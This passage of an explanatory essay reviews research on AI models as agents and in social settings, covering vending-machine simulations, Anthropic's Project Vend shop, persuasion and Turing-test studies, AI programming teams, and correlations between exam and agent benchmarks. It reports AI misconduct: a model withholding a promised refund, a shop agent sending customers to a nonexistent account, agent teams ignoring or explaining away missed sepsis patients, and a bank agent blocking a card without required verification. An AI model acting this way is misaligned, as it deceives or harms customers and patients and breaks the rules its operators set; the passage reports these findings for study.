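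No single decision is difficult, but the agent has to keep making reasonable ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of about $2,218 over five runs, though in its worst run it finished with $476, less than it started with. One person who played for five hours without preparation finished with $844. The model's average was higher, but a single beginner is a very weak baseline.

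In one failed run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock the vending machine with goods that hadn't arrived yet, and sales stopped. It decided to close the business, but the simulation kept charging the daily fee, so the model reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when such breakdowns happened and when the model's working memory filled up. The models seemed to misread one event and then build on that mistake, whereas a person would probably have checked whether the delivery had come.

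Andon Labs released a harder version in November 2025. It lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge or go out of business. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Some of this improvement came from dishonest behaviour. Opus 4.6, which had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it. Andon Labs estimated that a good player could make about $63,000 in the year, nearly eight times Opus 4.6's total. That estimate was calculated rather than taken from a person's score, so it indicates how much room models had to improve but not how well people would do.

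### A real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs also tested a model in a real business, in an experiment called Project Vend. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge and some baskets, with a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

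Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refused orders for dangerous items. But its net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, it stocked up on metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced a plan to end the discounts, but was offering them again within days.

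Claudius also told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. Around April 1 it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run a shop, but thought better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures.

The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius got a system for tracking customers, a stock list that showed what each item had cost, and better web search tools. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks in which it sold goods at a loss largely disappeared. Because the models and the tools changed together, it is unclear how much each contributed. Anthropic thought the required checks were among the most useful changes.

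Anthropic had less success with a second AI, Seymour Cash, which it added as chief executive to keep Claudius from giving things away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both AIs were language models with the same tendency to please people.

The new Claudius also nearly agreed to buy a large quantity of onions for January delivery at a price fixed in advance, before an employee mentioned that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. It offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A model that can pass a bar exam could probably have explained either rule if asked. As with the car-wash question, it had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it when nobody brought it up.

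By the autumn of 2026, models could at least start a more ambitious business. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes telling Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes' work a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a news service for people who sell equipment to local governments, which would report which park and water projects were being funded before bidding opened. Fable 5.2 read public agendas from 201 city and county governments, produced the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan with prices. This is far beyond anything Claudius attempted, but most of it is research and writing. To reach $20,000, the business would also need sales representatives to subscribe and, several months later, still find it worth paying for.

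## Dealing with people

Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, kept letting customers talk it into discounts. This doesn't show that language models are generally bad with people, as the nerd in the objection is, because people can be good with others in one way and bad in another. An advice columnist might be wise about a reader's quarrel with her boss but handle his own quarrels badly. A salesman who can charm a stranger for ten minutes may have colleagues who can't stand him.

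Models now outscore people on written questions about social situations and outperform professional persuaders in short text conversations. Researchers know much less about how models handle relationships and conflicts of interest over time, and the findings so far are less favorable.

### Written questions about people

*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) tested five chatbots on teamwork, using a test that resembles Sternberg's tests of tacit knowledge. In one of its 12 situations, you and a teammate are arguing heatedly about how to do a shared task. You have to choose the best and worst of four options: suggesting that an uninvolved colleague mediate, asking to postpone the discussion, trying to make your teammate give in by refuting his arguments, or insisting on your own solution.

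The answer key comes from 109 experts in team development, who rated every option. You gain a point for each choice that matches theirs and lose one for choosing the opposite, so scores run from −24 to 24. The 276 applicants for pilot training who took the test averaged 14.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, about 1.6 standard deviations higher, while ChatGPT and Gemini scored about the same as the applicants. The applicants are a demanding human baseline, because people competing for a job tend to do well on these tests. The answer key wasn't public, so the chatbots can't simply have memorised it.

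The five chatbots had some odd blind spots. In one situation, 59% of the applicants picked the best option, but none of the chatbots picked it in any of their ten attempts.

Results on tests of emotional intelligence are similar. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five such tests. In one item, the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness when an unpleasant supervisor leaves his workplace. The models averaged 81% across the five tests, and people averaged 56%.

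The human scores came from older studies, mostly of students, who may not have tried very hard. Some of the questions are available online. But Schlegel and colleagues also had GPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, and 467 people found them about as difficult overall as the originals. Other participants judged that 88% of the new scenarios weren't close copies of old ones. So GPT-4 must have had usable knowledge of how emotions work, not just a list of answers.

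Models can also keep track of what different people know and believe, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising hints and false beliefs, but it had trouble recognising faux pas. Further tests suggested that it could work out what the speaker probably didn't know but was too cautious to commit to an answer. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 beat adults on questions with six layers of people's thoughts about other people's thoughts.

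All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the results probably understate how well current ones would do on such tests. The results are also little evidence of how models behave, because the tests, like Sternberg's scenarios, present a problem that somebody else has formulated. That makes them academic tests about social life. Mittelstädt and colleagues warn that a chatbot that recognises the right thing to do won't necessarily do it.

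### Persuading strangers

A conversation is harder in one respect, because the other person can say anything. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a political or social question for ten minutes, either with each other or with GPT-4. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

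When GPT-4 had personal facts about a participant, the odds that the participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in a debate between two people without such facts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 64.4% of the time (0.644/0.356 is 1.81). Without the personal facts, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

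Salvi and colleagues originally concluded that GPT-4 became more persuasive by tailoring its arguments to the participant. In September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4 with and without personal information about the participant was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07). GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than ordinary people, but the experiment doesn't establish that the information was the reason.

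Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders, including experts, which is a much harder test than comparing them only with ordinary people. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, mostly about British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. Professional canvassers also took part, and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

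The table gives the average change in agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had a neutral chat about something else.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

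The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by only about a point, which may have been chance.

AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness among the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of *accurate* claims was a worse predictor, and listeners mostly couldn't tell true claims from false ones.

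This is a rather bookish way to win people over. The models had instructions to rely on information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by the same lead author, had found that strategy the most effective. The models won partly by knowing a lot and typing fast. Still, a model that can match coached champions when limited to human typing speed isn't socially inept, at least in writing.

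### Passing for human

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine might show intelligence by passing for a person in conversation. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes a test in which an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decides which is the person. An interrogator who guesses at random will mistake the machine for the person half the time.

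The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), covers 1,023 of these games. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so it seemed more human than the actual humans. But this happened only when its prompt told it to play an introverted young person who used slang. Without that part, they picked it 36% of the time. (ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, managed 23%.)

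Critics suspected that five minutes was too short. Jones and Bergen therefore ran 396 more games of 15 minutes each, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which was no longer available. Interrogators correctly identified the human in 41% of the games with GPT-5, so it still passed, though by a smaller margin than GPT-4.5.

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) removed the time limit and got a very different result. Only one of 37 interrogators mistook the machine for the human. But the study used GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, so the extra time may not explain the difference. Someone would have to run the untimed version with a current model to find out.

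Passing for human also requires only limited social skill. In 61% of the shorter games, interrogators made small talk about things like the other party's job or day. A model can do this well by being a believable stranger, without having to keep a promise, remember a slight or refuse a friend.

### From persuasion to allies

One might object that these survey experiments show almost nothing about whether an AI could build a following. A participant gives up very little by moving a slider a few points, while an ally has to keep helping when that requires sacrifice and other people are arguing against it.

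The follow-up results support this objection. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Also, all the conversations were between strangers, and people may listen more to someone they already trust.

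The best reply is that AI can change what people do as well as what they think. In another experiment in the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. But when the researchers offered participants a new bonus four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

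Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tried to get people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults in total, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other. These are large effects for conversations of about seven minutes.

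However, the conversations that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was only .05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. As in the racetrack study, the sample was small enough that a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. But the second experiment found a similar pattern. Giving people information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies was best for getting signatures, at 23.7 points.

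Most of the effect on signing came from people who already supported the cause. This weakens the reply if winning allies means converting opponents, but strengthens it if an AI could look for people who already half agree with it and get them to act, which is roughly how human movements recruit. An AI could also talk to the same person every week, though nobody can tell from a single conversation whether the effects of many would add up.

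The objection is also weaker than it seems. The canvassers' effects faded too, yet people clearly do win allies, partly through favours, shared work and years of acquaintance. These experiments included none of those, so the results leave open whether an AI could do the same.

An AI might have particular trouble getting people to trust it. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,552 people played classic economic games, such as the prisoner's dilemma. They trusted and cooperated with their partner significantly less when they knew it was a language model. An AI could hide what it is, and Jones warns in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that people should be much less confident about who they are talking to online. But a false identity is much harder to keep up for a year than for 15 minutes.

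People don't seem to discount an AI's arguments in the same way. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, participants recognised GPT-4 as an AI about three times in four, and it was still at least as persuasive as a person. Perhaps people will accept a good argument from an AI but hesitate to depend on the AI itself.

### Bargaining

Persuasion experiments also leave out the stakes people have in ordinary life. The participants had nothing to gain by changing the model's behaviour, and the model had nothing to lose, whereas Claudius's customers had a motive to influence it because they wanted cheap snacks.

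*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes a trading game in which each player receives coloured chips and privately learns what each colour is worth to them. A player's surplus is the value of their final chips minus the value of their starting chips. In the study, 216 people played the game, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro then played from the same starting positions. On the study's measure of surplus, the models scored 62% and the people 59%.

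The models and the people reached that result in different ways. According to a summary in *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), the models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often.

The models and people didn't play against each other, so this result doesn't show that they are equally good bargainers. Suppose a seller values a chip at 40 cents and a buyer values it at 60. Any price in between produces a total surplus of 20 cents. If the seller timidly accepts 41, the buyer gets 19 of the 20, but the group's total is the same as if they had split it evenly. A group of pushovers can therefore score very well when they trade with one another, though any one of them may do badly in a market with hard bargainers.

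*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, treats this as the central question for any firm that lets an AI bargain on its behalf. It proposes comparing each agent with the best strategy game theory allows. This would separate the value an agent creates from the value it gives to the other side, or destroys by stalling or by accepting a deal worse than none. The comparison would show much better than a group's average surplus whether a model can look after someone's interests.

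### Working in a team

Colleagues share a goal, but when they divide the work, each may assume that somebody else is dealing with a problem. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens to AI agents. They gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a condition that was fatal in the scenario if the program missed it. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. If the program treats *t* of the 100 patients in the test, the average cost in dollars is

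(4,000*t* + 500(100 − *t*)) / 100 = 500 + 35*t*.

A limit of $1,000 allows the program to treat at most 14 patients, but 28 had sepsis. Even a perfect program would have to either go over budget or let half of them die. Srinivasan and colleagues designed it this way to find out which compromise the agents would choose.

Teams generally chose to save more money and fewer patients than the single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did, which is equivalent to missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with the weaker Sonnet 4.6.

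Better models do not always make worse teams, as the second job shows. The agents had to build a program that recommends popular news articles while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing Mythos Preview only on news would have given no warning of what it would do with patients.

The transcripts help explain the sepsis result. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and discover that it missed patients. When they did, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as another agent's responsibility. Averaged over the five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team did. After Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference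 fell to 4 points, so these behaviours statistically explain about 84% of the gap. The connection was much weaker on the news job.

The most dependable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Neither reviewing each other's work nor having a group chat reliably helped the agents.

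Srinivasan and colleagues compare this behaviour to bystanders who fail to help in an emergency and to the organisational failures behind the *Challenger* disaster. Their study shows that a team made up of nine copies of a careful agent isn't necessarily careful, but it can't establish a level gap because they didn't give the job to any human teams. Staying within an assigned task also isn't obviously a mistake, since developers don't want agents rewriting things that nobody asked them to touch.

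### Where the divide runs

Social matters may be no harder for models than academic ones, and the main difference may be between written tests and sustained dealings with people. There is good evidence for the first part. Models beat most people on test questions about a person's feelings or an argument between teammates, and they should do badly on both if the subject were the obstacle.

The second half needs some correction. Models beat professionals at live conversation with strangers, which isn't a written test. Length doesn't seem to be the main difficulty either, because a model can work on a mathematics problem for days, while Claudius could give away a discount in a brief chat.

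A better guess is that models do well with people when they have one clear aim and nobody is trying to take advantage of them. The persuasion experiments meet both conditions, as exams do. A model running a shop has to please customers but also refuse them, and a model programming on a team has to decide whether to get involved when a colleague makes a mistake. In both roles, the model has to work out which of several aims should take priority, and the other people or agents may not help.

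This is only a guess, because the evidence about longer dealings comes from a few studies. Some used models that are now old, and most lacked a proper human baseline. In a fairer test, a current model and some experienced managers would run similar shops for several months, with the same customers trying to get discounts from both.

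## Whether models that do well on exams also do well as agents

Language models rank higher against people on exams than at running a shop. But the model with the best exam results could still run a shop better than the other models. Public tables now include enough scores to check whether models that do better on exams also tend to do better as agents.

Across models from the past few years, exam scores and performance as an agent are strongly correlated. The correlation seems to be weaker among models released at about the same time, and in one study of bank customer service it nearly disappears. Much of this difference arises because newer models are better at almost everything.

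### How much one number explains

For each pair of benchmarks, Epoch AI ranked the models tested on both and calculated the rank correlation, which measures how well the two rankings agree. The median correlation was .73 across all pairs, .79 for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and .68 for two of different kinds.

The benchmarks were grouped into mathematics, coding, reasoning and everything else, so the correlation of .68 isn't between exams and agent work. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common, and a correlation from five models can easily be much too high or too low. Still, a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

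Principal component analysis summarises many scores with fewer numbers. The first component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

With two tests, one can do this by hand. Put both sets of scores on the same scale, so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) Call a model's two scores *x* and *y*, and let *r* be the correlation between them, which we assume is positive. The first component is (*x* + *y*)/√2, which is essentially the model's average result. Its variance is

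(1 + 1 + 2*r*) / 2 = 1 + *r*.

The second component is (*x* − *y*)/√2, which measures how much better the model does on one test than on the other. Its variance is 1 − *r*. The total variance is 2, so the first component's share is (1 + *r*)/2. If *r* is .68, the share is 84%.

With two completely unrelated tests, the first component would already explain 50% of the variance, or one test's worth, so a large first component is less impressive than it looks when there are only a few tests. The second test is still worth running, because a correlation of .68 squared is .46, which means that the scores on one test account for less than half of the variation in the other.

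*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) covers more tests and many more models. It applies factor analysis, a close relative of principal component analysis, to the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 60% usual in people.

Their ten benchmarks include both exams and agent tests. Each has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor:

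| Benchmark | Type | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science exam | .94 |
| AIME 2025 | School mathematics competition | .87 |
| Terminal-Bench | Agent work in a terminal | .83 |
| τ-Bench | Agent serving simulated customers | .82 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | .77 |

The agent tests don't form a group of their own. If GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench shared only the factor, their correlation would be the product of their loadings, about .79. On this evidence, if we know only the science scores of two models, the one with the higher score is probably the better agent.

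Time horizons give a similar result. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

*σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* controls how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve that goes from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

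This one number accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. GPQA Diamond scores alone accounted for 75%, although GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice exam and METR's tasks involve hours of programming. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, predicted the horizons less accurately than guessing the average every time. This is probably an accident of which models had taken both tests, because fixing bugs is unlikely to have so little to do with other programming.

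### What is left over

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of a larger and more varied set of benchmarks accounts for only about half of the variance. This component again looks like general capability, because every benchmark with a large weight in it, from GPQA Diamond to SWE-bench Verified, has a positive weight.

The second component is much weaker, and only just larger than random numbers would produce. Four agent tests have large positive weights: one of office work in a simulated company, two of operating a computer's desktop, and one of building factories in the game *Factorio*. The tests with large negative weights are a video test, a visual physics test and the hardest level of FrontierMath. So a model that scores high on this component is better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general level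 would suggest.

The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5, so Epoch called it "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked at where their single number predicted results poorly. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test with images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

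Claudiness is the closest thing in these tables to a separate practical ability. But vision and mathematics have weights in the same direction, and GPQA Diamond has no large weight in either direction, so Claudiness doesn't separate exams from agent work in general. It is also based mostly on models from 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI thinks it reflects Anthropic's decision to concentrate on coding agents.

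Small differences of this kind can matter a lot when two models are close in general capability, as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were when Epoch tried them on its own work.

### Progress that lifts every score

A table of language model scores may include GPT-4 and a model from three years later that is better at everything, and this alone will produce a correlation between any two benchmarks. This doesn't happen when psychologists give a group of adults two tests, because nobody in the group is an earlier version of somebody else.

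Suppose that a model's academic score is *T* + *A* and its practical score is *T* + *P*. Here *T* depends only on the year the model came out, while *A* and *P* are the model's own strengths, which have nothing to do with each other or with the year. Let *T* have a variance of 4, and let *A* and *P* each have a variance of 1. Each score then has a variance of 5. The two scores share only *T*, so their covariance is 4, and the correlation is

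*r* = 4 / √(5 × 5) = .80.

Models from a single year all have the same *T*, so only *A* and *P* vary, and the correlation is zero. A company choosing between two models from that year would learn nothing about their practical ability from their exam scores, even though the correlation across all years is higher than Epoch's median.

The example also works if *A* and *P* are related. If their correlation is *s*, the correlation across all years is (4 + *s*)/5.

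| Correlation within one year | Correlation across all years |
|---|---|
| −.50 | .70 |
| 0 | .80 |
| .50 | .90 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the models that do better on exams within each year tend to do worse as agents, yet the correlation across all years is still .70. We can therefore infer little about the correlation within a year from a high correlation across all years, unless we know how much of the variance comes from the trend over time.

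Epoch AI itself warns that how closely two benchmarks agree depends partly on which models they cover. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on nearly any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings have more room to differ from those of other tests.

The real trend is smaller than the one in the example, at least for academic tests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to remove the trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and graduate science. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below it. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance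 in scores, depending on the benchmark.

With the trend over time removed, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. For five tests with the same correlation *r* between every pair, the share is (1 + 4*r*)/5, so this is equivalent to a drop in *r* from about .88 to .71. Models that were good for their date on one benchmark were usually good for their date on the others, which is strong evidence that progress over time doesn't explain the whole general factor. But none of the five benchmarks tests agents, so this isn't direct evidence about practical ability.

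Model size, meaning the number of adjustable values inside a model, can move every score at once, as release date does. A company may release a large model and a small, cheap one on the same day, and the large one will usually score higher on most tests. In Kearns's 2025 Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the dominant factor in scores from a public leaderboard appears to stand in for model size. Correcting the scores with a trend line based on release date wouldn't remove the effect of size.

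Whether to control for model size and release date depends on the question. A forecast of what next year's bigger models will be like should not control for either, since those models will probably have improved on exams and agent tasks together. But to find out whether the best current model at mathematics is also the best at managing projects, one should compare models of similar size and age, because the overall correlation could be badly misleading.

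### Did the general factor shrink?

Krakauer also argues that the general factor rose and then fell. He divided the models into four periods and analyzed each separately, using the same benchmarks as before except graduate science, which left four.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
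| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. In Krakauer's view, every company in 2023 and early 2024 was following the same recipe, a bigger model with more data, so models differed mainly in how far they had scaled. Krakauer thinks companies then began to specialise, and a model that was good at one thing was no longer necessarily as good at others.

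The last figure comes from only four models, so it can't support that story, plausible as it is. To see how large the first component could get by chance, Krakauer shuffled the scores within each benchmark, which removes any real connection between benchmarks. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component explained at least 64% of the variance (an eigenvalue of 2.56 out of 4) in about one shuffle in twenty. With only four models, chance would produce a share that large more often. The 64% could therefore mean that the last period had no general factor left or still had a fairly strong one. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small for a statistical test and treats the result as a description.

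He puts more weight on the earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, or to 77% with graduate science included. These samples are small too. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from .90 among eight models to .73 among seven, and a difference of that size for any single pair of benchmarks could easily be due to chance.

Krakauer says the trend can't explain the fall, because models within a period were released close together. But the period with the 92% figure lasted about a year, twice as long as the next one, and progress in 2023 was very fast, so there was more of a shared trend to push the figure up. Another possible cause is that the benchmarks were getting too easy. Once the leading models get nearly every school arithmetic problem right, the small differences that remain are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate with anything.

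The fall, if it is real, reflects a split within academic ability rather than between book smarts and practical ability. The second component in the last period separates competition mathematics, where reasoning models did especially well, from general knowledge and easier problems.

### Predicting agents from exam questions

Two studies from 2026 took a more direct approach, using models' answers to ordinary test questions to try to predict how well the same models would do as agents. Their results seem to conflict.

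The more optimistic paper is *PACE*, by Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026). Running a model through a full agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars, so they looked for a cheap substitute. They started with about 60,000 questions from 19 benchmarks that don't involve agents, covering areas such as knowledge, logic, planning and images. They checked how closely models' results on each question followed their scores on the agent benchmark. They picked 100 questions, based partly on this correlation and partly on how well the questions captured the main differences between models in general, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's agent score from its answers.

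With so many questions and only 14 models, some questions are bound to match the agent scores by luck. Song and colleagues therefore left out one model at a time, chose the questions and fitted the formula using the other 13, and predicted the left-out model's score.

| Agent benchmark | What the agent does | Average error (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers questions by searching the web | 5.8 | .79 |
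| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes bugs in software | 2.1 | .67 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixes bugs reported with images | 2.2 | .89 |
| SWT-Bench | Writes tests that expose bugs | 5.1 | .89 |

The predictions were off by 3.8 points on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was .81. Given two models, the method picked the better agent 84% of the time. SWE-bench Verified had the smallest error but also the weakest rank correlation, presumably because the models' scores were so close together that any sensible guess would have been nearly right.

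The chosen questions often had little to do with the agent task. For SWE-bench Verified, which is entirely text, 65 of the 100 questions tested visual understanding and only 7 tested writing code. Song and colleagues explain that nearly all the models could already answer the coding questions, so those questions didn't help tell the models apart. Picture puzzles could still separate them. If models have something like a general factor, it makes sense that these puzzles would help predict coding performance, since any question that separates strong models from weak ones would predict performance on every task to some degree.

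An ordinary exam, however, is quite different from a set of well-chosen questions. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) give the example of six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, but differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. They conclude that general exams are a poor guide to agent ability.

That example exaggerates the problem. Six models within two points of each other are a severe case of range restriction, as if a psychologist had tested only students from one elite college. The MMLU scores also came from the models before their final training, and the SWE-bench scores came from the finished versions, so the final training could account for some of the gap. Qin and colleagues then turned records of successful agent work into exam questions, for example by showing a model the first few steps of a job and asking it to choose the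 next one. Scores on these questions followed SWE-bench results much more closely. So an exam can predict agent work fairly well if it tests the right skills.

### A bank with fifteen clerks

The less optimistic study is *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It tested 15 models as customer service agents for a simulated bank, with another language model playing the customers. The agents had to follow the bank's rules, such as checking a customer's identity before acting on an account. Each model handled about 97 cases.

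Guo and colleagues gave each model seven exam-type scores, including scores for knowledge, reasoning, handling long documents and identifying which of its own answers were likely to be wrong. They used these scores to predict how well the model would do at the bank. To predict the results of one company's models, they fitted the formula only to other companies' models, so that Claude Sonnet's results couldn't affect the prediction for Claude Opus.

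The rank correlation between predicted and actual results was .42. The predictions removed 38% of the squared error that one would make by guessing the average for every model. Guo and colleagues then scored what the agents had actually done in each case, such as how well they planned, chose their next action, recovered from mistakes and knew when to stop. With those scores in place of the exam scores, the figure rose to 70%. (This comparison flatters the second method, since the scores for conduct come from the same cases as the results.)

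Exam scores did even less to predict the overall score for conduct. Guo and colleagues publish the predicted and actual scores for every model, and by the same measure the predictions removed 37% of the error. Most of that reduction comes from MiniMax M3, which came last on three of the seven exam scores and, as predicted, last at the bank. Without it, the reduction falls to about 13%, and the rank correlation among the other 14 models is −.02. This correlation slightly understates how well exams predict conduct, because leaving out a company with strong models also lowers the average that its predictions start from, but it is still far below .81.

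Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest predicted score of all 15 models but came second from last. All three Claude models did 5 to 8 points better than predicted. These differences don't seem to be due to chance. When Guo and colleagues split the tasks into two sets and repeated the analysis on each, the models that did better than predicted on one set mostly did so on the other, with a rank correlation of .80.

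To see what was going wrong, they put three of the models in identical situations, partway through the same conversations. In one, a customer's card had been stolen. Gemini 3.1 Pro permanently blocked the card without the required verification on all three attempts. It also did so on all three attempts when its instructions told it to identify the applicable requirements before acting. Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 didn't make this mistake, though they hadn't finished protecting the card by the end of that step either.

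Models that were better at following precise format instructions on exams were worse at recovering from mistakes at the bank, with a correlation of −.75. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 had the lowest scores for format and the highest for recovery. Without the Claude models the correlation was −.42, which could easily be chance with 12 models. Following format instructions well clearly doesn't make a model better at fixing its errors, but it would be unwise to conclude that it makes a model worse.

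### How both results can hold

The two studies measured different things, and there are at least three reasons why the first would find a closer link.

Song and colleagues used agent scores to choose their questions, so they could keep the few that happened to separate good agents from bad ones and ignore the other 59,900. Guo and colleagues used whole exams, where thousands of other questions also count toward the score. Song and colleagues show that test questions contain information about agent ability, but Guo and colleagues show that an ordinary set of exam scores is an unreliable way to get it.

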